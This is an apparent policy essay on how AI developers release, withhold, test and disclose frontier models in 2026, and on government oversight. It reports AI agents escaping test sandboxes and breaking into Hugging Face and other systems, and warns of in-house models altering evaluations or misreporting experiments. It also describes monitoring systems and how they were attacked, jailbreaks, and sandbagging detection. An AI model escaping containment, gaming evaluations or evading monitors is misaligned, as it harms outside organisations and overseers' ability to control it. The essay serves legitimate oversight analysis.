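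Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standards for release, but outsiders can't check whether it did, because OpenAI never published a standard for scope and honest reporting that 6.1 failed and 6.2 passed.

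### Publishing the results and keeping the model

A developer can also share what a model produces without sharing the model. Mills describes a debate in which some people would keep the most advanced systems inside the companies and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. Anthropic already does something similar when Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws.

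The clearest examples come from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which it described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. Pachocki recalled that after an upgrade to one internal model, answers to long-standing questions began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread.

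Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics precisely enough that a computer can check every step. A successful check makes a gap in the logic very unlikely, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Human referees have to check those results, and they can spend months on one difficult paper. OpenAI may therefore have given mathematicians a backlog like the one that Glasswing created for software maintainers.

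The other example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers that had been unsettled for more than 150 years. An Anthropic mathematician presented the proof, using an unreleased research version of Claude. thezvi called it a "claimed Lean proof", which was accurate in November. Independent mathematicians would need to rerun the Lean check, confirm that the proof relies on no unproved assumptions, and compare the formal statement with the original conjecture before the result could be treated as established.

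Keeping a model in-house and publishing only its results suits mathematics because people can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it, and most proofs are harmless. It suits other fields less well because a working exploit is easy to check but dangerous to publish, and a proposed drug may need years of trials before anyone knows if it works. The developer also decides which problems the model works on, and its staff must still run the model in-house to get any results.

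### Why staying in-house is not containment

When Mills asked about the employees' fears, an Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models as well as what it releases. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more work on security.

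Employees usually use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments, often on the systems they will use to build the next model. Higher productivity is a strong reason to do so. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive on average.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, as thezvi quotes it, warns that a model used in-house could alter evaluation results, produce unsuitable training data or give researchers a misleading account of an experiment. Each contribution could look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm. But if reviewers missed it, it could weaken the safety measures on later models, including ones the company releases.

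Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview to reduce such risks. It was the company's first review of this kind before internal deployment, and the company wanted assurance that the model wouldn't damage its systems. The model passed, and Anthropic later called it the best-aligned model it had trained. But the company also described rare problematic actions by early internal versions, and problems in its own safety processes that it found only after using the model.

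A one-day review is good at catching common faults but not rare ones. If a model does something destructive once in 10,000 tasks, reviewers who try 1,000 tasks have only about a 10% chance of seeing it, while employees who then run 100,000 should expect about ten cases. The review was still better than nothing, and other developers could easily copy it, but it can't replace monitoring during use.

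Monitoring needs testing too. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest evidence that a model can cause harm without being released came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. About 700 AI agents took part, according to an investigation that METR published in August. Astra was not involved.

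Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was using on its public products at the time and believes they would have prevented the incident (OpenAI). Its customers were therefore using better-protected models than its testers were. OpenAI had made the test models less likely to refuse so that it could measure what an attacker might get from them. Testers need to do this to learn how dangerous a model is, but it means a developer may face its greatest risk of an accident while gathering the evidence for a release decision.

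There have been similar incidents. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The cases varied in seriousness. Rai mentions an experimental model that accessed an Australian health system's database, while OpenAI said the information its models had reached on two US government websites was already public.

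### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI responded by stopping parts of its own work, which goes further than withholding a product.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI paused | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| July, after the incident | Use of advanced models in its research systems for runs that could execute code or reach the internet | In a restricted form fairly quickly, then case by case |
| 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls | As each task met the new requirements; many were still on hold on 18 August |
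| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| Announced 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
| 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 1 October |

During the summer pauses, OpenAI separated risky tasks more strictly from the internet and from one another. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training or test run that used tools. OpenAI says that in the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should stop the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about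 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

The September pause followed a failure of the new precautions. A research model that OpenAI had meant to work offline gained limited internet access during training. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, well within the target, but that the run continued for about another two and a half hours. If this was one of the most serious alerts, the response was much slower than OpenAI's rule allowed.

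Over the next 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped from isolated environments and reached the internet. The company fixed the flaws it found, and reported no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. In October, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*).

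The pauses show that a developer can stop using a powerful model and return to it with better protection. They also weaken the case for relying on keeping models unreleased, because holding back GPT-6.1 Astra did not prevent the September incident, which involved a different research model. People who want to stop training can point to both incidents as evidence that the danger comes before deployment. Their opponents can reply that OpenAI learned a good deal about containment by testing its models, which it had to build first.

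### What outsiders could be told

Customers can report faults in a public model, and independent researchers can test the model themselves. With an internal model, outsiders depend almost entirely on what its developer tells them. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose facts that developers should disclose about any model they use for privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining important infrastructure. The proposal also covers models sold to customers, because developers can use those for sensitive internal work too.

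Their questions cover capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. For example, they ask how long models work without human direction, how much of a company's computing goes to internal models, how it has tried to defeat its own monitoring, and who has access. They give priority to four disclosures that they think would be informative without burdening companies much:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
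- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- which safety measures apply to the internal models
- what share of changes to the systems that train its most advanced models a human expert reviews, and how

Knowing what share of changes experts review would be especially useful for judging the risk that a model corrupts its successors. A harmful change has to get past a person if experts review nearly every one, but if they review only one in 50, the company depends mostly on automated checks, some of which other models may have written.

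Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report whenever their internal use of models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. A report tied to a product launch could come too late or omit models that are never released. They suggest publishing a summary and sending sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

Disclosure also has risks. A detailed account of a monitoring system could help someone evade it, and news that one company has moved much more computing to internal research could push its rivals to do the same. Confidential reports reduce both risks. Companies may also look less closely for faults if they must report what they find, and this is harder to address.

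The greatest weakness is that readers can't verify most of these reports. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later expose them, but this deterrent depends on someone eventually getting access to the facts. As a more direct check, they point to a joint risk assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

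### What the law already requires

Three sets of rules partly cover models kept in-house, not counting rules on outside audits and testing before release. The table follows Charnock and colleagues' account of them.

| Rules | What developers must report about internal use | Serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A public framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and quarterly summaries of their assessments for the state | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
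| New York's RAISE Act | A framework covering the same risks, and confidential quarterly summaries | – |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A description of how each model has been and will be used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

New York's law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The EU code is voluntary, though companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act.

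California's law therefore has the most direct effect on American developers for now. It requires them to address the possibility that an internal model gets around human oversight, which worries many of Mills's sources. But neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies which facts about internal deployment a developer must disclose or publish. A company could publish a framework and send California its quarterly summaries without telling the public how many changes to its training systems were made without human review.

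## The case for letting an outside body decide

Most of what anyone learns about a new model, including what is in California's quarterly summaries, comes from the company that built it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive also decides, alone or with one colleague, whether the risk is acceptable. People who want an outside body to decide argue that whoever profits from a release should not measure the danger alone or decide alone what to do about it. A drug company runs its own trials, but a regulator checks the data and decides whether the company may sell the drug.

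A developer chooses which tests to run, how hard to push the model, when to stop testing and which results to publish. These choices take judgement, and the people making them know when the launch is due. If they get it wrong, much of the harm falls on people outside the company. This argument for an outside body doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest.

Some support for this view comes from inside the industry. Days before Anthropic became the test case, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able "to block or deter deployment" of a model found unacceptably risky in a third-party assessment. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, according to Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

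An outside body could have the power to test a model, publish its findings, or delay or stop the release. Different bodies can hold these powers, but each power is weak without the others. A tester who can't publish can only warn the developer, and one who can publish but can't stop a release must rely on customers or lawmakers to read the report. An official who can stop a release but lacks good tests may stop the wrong model.

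### Testers without a veto

The UK's AISI, the US government's CAISI and the independent evaluation group METR do much of the best-known outside testing. None of them can stop a release, and they usually need the developer's consent to test a model before its launch.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department. It tests unreleased models for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with major developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI were already working with it.

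Outside testing can make a product safer even when the testers have no veto. Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI several early versions of the classifiers that protect its models against jailbreaks. The government testers found a range of weaknesses, some before Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 went on sale and some after, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the system.

AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows what a tester can do with the power to publish. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a network in 3 of 10 attempts. Hardly anyone could try Mythos Preview, so without AISI most people would have had only Anthropic's word for how dangerous it was. But Anthropic itself chose to restrict the model, and AISI could not have stopped the company from selling it to everyone. AISI's July report with CAISI on Kimi K3 also didn't stop Moonshot from releasing the weights.

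Testers aren't always free to publish, either. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its 2025 report on GPT-5, and described this requirement as an exception to its usual practice. Developers have good reasons to check for trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. But a tester who hopes for early access to the next model also has a reason not to annoy the company. It would help if developers could remove only this kind of information, and if testers could say how much the developers had removed.

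### How much testers can see

The quality of an outside test depends heavily on access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers and sometimes the chain of thought. They learn more if the developer supplies a version without trained refusals and lets them switch off the classifiers, because otherwise they may mistake a refusal for inability. Grey-box access also lets testers retrain the model on their own data and see the probability it assigns to each possible next piece of text. They can use these probabilities to estimate how often the model would do something without waiting for it to appear in a sample. White-box access lets testers inspect the model's internal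 activity, which may help them notice when the model is deliberately underperforming.

The paper combines these into three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without refusals | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, assertions about the developer's own tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
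| AL2 | Adds retraining, probabilities and classifier responses | Adds tool settings and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds internal activity and full access to the classifiers | Adds the make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues interpret this as requiring at least AL1, but their interpretation is not official.

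The code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week they can run existing tests, but they usually can't design new ones or fix and rerun a test that fails, so they may miss a dangerous ability and report that they found none. METR has also had to rely on OpenAI's assurance, which it could not check, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

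Testers with more access can leak more. The probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a dishonest tester could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan an attack. The paper argues that developers can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting accounts and logging what testers do. It describes AL2 as clearly feasible for companies today, because that level is unlikely to create significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle any that remain. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

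### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's first step towards a larger government role was voluntary. He signed an order on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with officials to choose those partners.

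Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. He told them to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The plan closely resembles Project Glasswing, except that the government helps choose the defenders. The "covered" designation is based only on hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would not qualify.

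The order expressly rules out using its provisions to create mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted defenders on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and including Anthropic's own employees. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

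The government was concerned about a jailbreak. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, making a cyber weapon operable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only after it refused. The partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that supplies it with computing power.

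Anthropic, by contrast, wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. Anthropic argued that if regulators applied this standard to everyone, no leading developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak.

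Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), says that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement left out. Anthropic tested eight other models on that task, and all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. If those tests were fair, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government did not set out its evidence in the letter.

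On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. According to Tech Policy Press, the new letter also covered those organisations' foreign employees. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. In the meantime it had trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

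This makes the original order harder to defend. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, and the government had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Sacks may have known something that Anthropic couldn't mention or didn't understand. Still, the public can't tell whether Commerce prevented a serious attack or took a useful product away for 18 days over a routine finding.

Anthropic's proposed remedy is a common scale for jailbreaks, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

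- how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first of these, a version of marginal risk. Officials could reasonably want someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

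### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

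Bloomberg made the letter public on 16 June. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis odd. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but restricted nearly all foreigners. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

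The harder legal question is whether answering a prompt exports anything. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rule clearly could apply to an employee who handles a model's weights. But a customer who sends a prompt receives only an answer, not the weights or source code. The Commerce Department has in the past treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

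The government would likely reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, and Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review essay answers by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes a program's compiled version, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. If that possibility doesn't make compiled software a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

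Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic and called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers could contain instructions for cyberattacks. But Commerce restricted whole models rather than particular answers, so it would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the controlled answers from the rest. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

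The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Withdrawing the licence requirement did not remove the government's power to impose it again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes a continuing risk that the government could turn Anthropic's models off again.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

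OpenAI reached a similar outcome without an order. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and Sam Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI released the model to only about 20 partners.

Quartz (2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which wanted time to test the model's security before a wider release. OpenAI described the arrangement as a limited preview for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer, which would give officials a much larger role than being informed of who the partners were.

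OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems, and said it should not become the long-term default. Altman accepted the case for extensive safety testing, but TechCentral reports that he wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and no public order required it. But the request came two weeks after Commerce had shut down a competitor's best models, so refusing would have looked risky. A request also gives a company less to challenge in court than an order does. OpenAI accepted the limit as the quickest route to a broad release, which it hoped to make within weeks.

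### The position in December 2026

The voluntary framework promised in June was ready by August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. The companies at the meeting agreed to it. Fortune (2026) found that the public and much of the industry still didn't know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

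On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) notes that the White House has considered making it binding.

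The signatories met officials again on 3 December and agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By 31 December, each company should form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. It is therefore too early to judge whether the accord works, but letting each company hire its own auditor is already a weakness, because the company could prefer a lenient one.

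Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to accept embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Unlike testers given the usual week of access, embedded evaluators could examine models long before launch, including models the company never plans to sell. How much outsiders gain will depend on whether the evaluators can publish without the company's approval and whether the company can remove them after an unfavorable report.

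The EU has the clearest legal power to stop a model. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. However, developers don't need the Commission's permission to launch a model, and a recall is much more effective for a hosted model than for weights that people have already downloaded.

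American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risk, but a developer can report that none were. The state can seek fines for breaches, but the law does not give it the power to approve releases in advance. New York's RAISE Act, which is not yet in force, also works mainly through reporting.

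| Body | Testing | Publishing | Stopping a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, CAISI and METR | Before launch, usually with the developer's consent | Yes, sometimes within limits agreed with the developer | No |
| NSA, under the June order | If the developer offers the model | Tests are classified; officials may share results with developers | No |
| US Commerce Department | Through CAISI | Its licence letters are private | Restricted two models in June, on disputed legal grounds |
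| European Commission | Can evaluate models under the AI Act | Not its main role | Can seek restriction or withdrawal in the EU, backed by fines |

### Political favour

The events of June gave critics of government control their best example. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. When Commerce acted against Fable, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. Anthropic was preparing to go public, so a threat to its main products gave officials leverage in unrelated disputes.

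The government may have used force against Anthropic only because persuasion had failed. Officials were worried about models from both companies, and OpenAI agreed to limit its launch, whereas Anthropic, by Sacks's account, refused to fix or withdraw Fable. This explanation would clear the government of favouritism, but companies would still have learned that their treatment depends on how cooperative they are, which gives them little idea of what a safe model looks like.

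Supporters of an outside body reply that these are faults of the method Commerce used. They would have Congress define the standard and procedure, as Rozenshtein recommends, and apply the same rules to every leading developer. Some independence from the White House would help, as would written decisions that companies could appeal. These protections would reduce the danger but not remove it, because politicians would still appoint the body's officials and set its budget.

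Companies can show favour too. Anthropic picked the members of Project Glasswing, and its customers could not appeal if it left them out. Moving the decision to government gives the public some influence over it through elections and courts, but the public loses much of that influence when the threshold is classified and the list of partners is secret.

### Delay

A government review also takes time, and defenders have to wait too. When Commerce suspended Mythos 5, vetted security teams lost access with everyone else, and some waited longer to regain it than the first group of American organisations. The teams could still use Anthropic's other models.

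A review with a fixed length would be much easier to plan for. The June order allows up to 30 days, and 20 business days is about four weeks. If open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity, as AISI estimated, a month's review uses up between a seventh and a quarter of the lead. That is a serious loss if defenders also have to wait, but much less serious if selected defenders get the model during testing. The June order doesn't build in this overlap, because the 30 days come before other trusted partners receive the model.

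Testers could also start on earlier versions during training. They would then need to check that their findings still held for the finished model, since a developer may change the model substantially in the last few weeks.

Some delays would protect nobody, because a US agency can hold up OpenAI while Moonshot releases similar weights in China that American users can download the same day. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that export controls only work where physical chokepoints exist. That is right about weights that people can copy freely, but too strong for hosted models, since Anthropic cut off access worldwide in a few hours. For a delay to matter when weights can be copied, an outside body would need either cooperation from other governments or domestic developers with a large enough lead over foreign ones.

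### Expertise

The remaining worry is that officials won't understand the models well enough to judge them. If Anthropic's account of what happened in June is right, Commerce treated a capability as a new threat when several older models already had it. The people who know a model best work for its developer, which can usually pay them more than a government can.

Some of this expertise already exists in government. AISI and CAISI have tested many models, and the NSA knows things about foreign attackers that no company does. A company can also be wrong about its own product, as OpenAI was when its test environment failed to contain its agents in July. The better criticism of Commerce is that it doesn't appear to have waited for its own specialists to compare Fable with other models before it acted. Requiring a written technical assessment before any order to stop a release would address this.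 Emergency orders could be exempt for a few days.

Government testers also need computing power and help from people who know the model. After the suspension, Anthropic promised both, along with earlier access to its models and safeguards. Its engineers could save testers weeks of work, but a regulator that relies on a company's staff and computers will find it harder to rule against that company. Funding the testing through a fee on all large developers would reduce this dependence, since no single company could withdraw the money after an unwelcome result.

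## Whether a finding can be reported without handing over its use

An official who has to rule on a model needs to be able to check its developer's claims. But much of the information that would help the official check a dangerous ability could also help someone else use it. The four views on release partly reflect different opinions about how far a developer can enable the checking without enabling the use. People who favour wide release doubt that this separation lasts, because a capable team that learns something is possible can often work out how to do it. People who would give defenders access first need the separation to last only until the fixes are out. The separation matters most to those who would keep models in-house or leave the decision to an outside body, because the public would then have to accept conclusions drawn from evidence it mostly can't see.

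### What each layer of a report gives away

A developer can describe the same finding in more or less detail, from a one-line claim to a working attack.

| What the developer publishes | Use to someone checking the claim | Use to someone planning harm |
|---|---|---|
| The bare claim | Very little beyond the developer's reputation | Knowledge that the effort can succeed |
| Scores | A comparison with other models or with people | A guide to which model to try |
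| The protocol: tools, number of attempts, method of marking | A way to judge whether the test supports the claim | Some hints about elicitation |
| The test items | A chance to rerun the test and find mistakes in it | In biology, a list of the problems worth solving |
| Transcripts of the model's answers | Evidence of whether the model reasoned, guessed or cheated | Possibly the harmful answers themselves |
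| Working artefacts, such as a program that breaks into a computer | Nearly conclusive proof | The means to do it |

The test protocol usually helps honest readers far more than attackers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times for flaws in Firefox 147, while Claude Opus 4.6 had managed it twice in several hundred attempts. They explain in a footnote that the target imitated one part of Firefox, without the sandbox or the browser's other outer defences. Without that footnote, readers could easily conclude that Mythos Preview could take over the computer of anyone running Firefox. The footnote gave attackers nothing they could use, and Mozilla had already fixed the flaws with Firefox 148.

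Which part of a finding is dangerous to release depends on the subject. In mathematics, the artefact is a proof, which is usually harmless and is also the best evidence for the finding. With a jailbreak, the protocol is also the artefact, because a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards works for anyone who copies it.

Developers can publish a lot without giving away anything dangerous. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview is 244 pages long, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that it was the first card the company had published for a model it wasn't selling. But almost none of the card's readers could repeat the tests, because they didn't have access to the model.

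### Proxy questions and withheld test sets

The questions that best measure dangerous knowledge tend to come closest to containing it. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore wrote 3,668 multiple-choice proxy questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, covering knowledge that leads up to, resembles or is a component of hazardous knowledge. They removed sensitive items and published the rest so that anyone could run the test. They also used the benchmark to study unlearning, or training a model to lose particular knowledge.

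A proxy supports a claim about danger only if a model's safe knowledge is a good indication of its hazardous knowledge. It usually is when the model learned both from the same scientific literature. The connection is weaker after unlearning, because a developer might remove what the public questions cover and leave more dangerous knowledge in place. Published questions can also end up in training data, and a high score may then show only that the model remembers the answers. Multiple-choice questions also reveal little about whether a model could guide someone through a difficult experiment.

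The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems that arise in laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists who could search the internet averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, ahead of 94% of the experts. The researchers published the scores and described how they had built the test, but they offered the questions only to selected developers and researchers.

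This is better evidence of practical help than a WMDP score, but harder for outsiders to check. Experts might average 22% because the questions are hard, or because some are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. Someone with the questions could find out which in a few days, but most readers have to trust the researchers' review.

Undiscovered software flaws provide a natural kind of withheld test. Carlini and colleagues had nearly exhausted their older benchmarks, and when they asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in the Linux kernel, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. They therefore relied more on zero-days, flaws nobody had known about, because the answers could not have been in the training data. Once the details of a flaw are public, later models can learn about it, so it is no longer a clean test.

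### A standard for reporting the test

When readers can't see the questions, they depend heavily on the description of the test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) tried to improve these descriptions in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations that they developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It asks developers to explain:

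- which threat the test bears on
- how they wrote and marked the questions
- how they elicited the model's best performance
- how well the model did, and how well people or other baselines did
- how they interpreted the result

Suppose a company announces that its model scored 60% on a private virology test. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether it is alarming or trivial. They can judge it without seeing any of the questions if the company adds that the test has 200 questions, that experts given a day to work scored 40%, and that it had decided beforehand to treat any score above 50% as a warning. They can also notice if the company then ignored that warning.

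A standard like this can't stop a company from choosing easy tests or reporting them falsely, but it makes omissions easier to spot. Of everything a developer might add to a system card, these details offer the most benefit for the least danger, and safety is rarely a good reason to leave them out.

### Tiered access to sensitive data

Sometimes other researchers need the data itself. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues faced this problem in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). Companies that make DNA to order use software to recognise requests for dangerous proteins. The researchers, led by a team at Microsoft, used AI tools to design altered versions of such proteins on a computer, and the screening software missed many of them.

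The researchers told the people responsible for the software before they told the public. After most of the tools had been improved, the tools detected on average about 97% of the altered versions that the researchers thought most likely to work. The paper disclosed the weakness and the repair, but not the full set of sequences. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, controls access to the sensitive data and code. It considers who is asking and why, and applies stricter conditions to more hazardous material.

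Giving the data only to vetted researchers is close to what the US biosecurity board wanted for the H5N1 papers in 2012 and couldn't find. It allows a specialist to repeat the work, which a redacted paper doesn't. But somebody has to pay for the vetting for as long as the data stays dangerous, and a good scientist at an unfamiliar institution may find it harder to get approval. An approved researcher can also pass a file to an unapproved colleague. IBBIS could reduce that risk for some studies by letting researchers test their software against the data on its servers.

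### Proving a flaw before describing it

In April 2026 Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws. Over 99% of them had no patch, so Anthropic couldn't publish the evidence without helping attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding it made some claims hard to verify, and used cryptographic hashes to let readers check part of them later.

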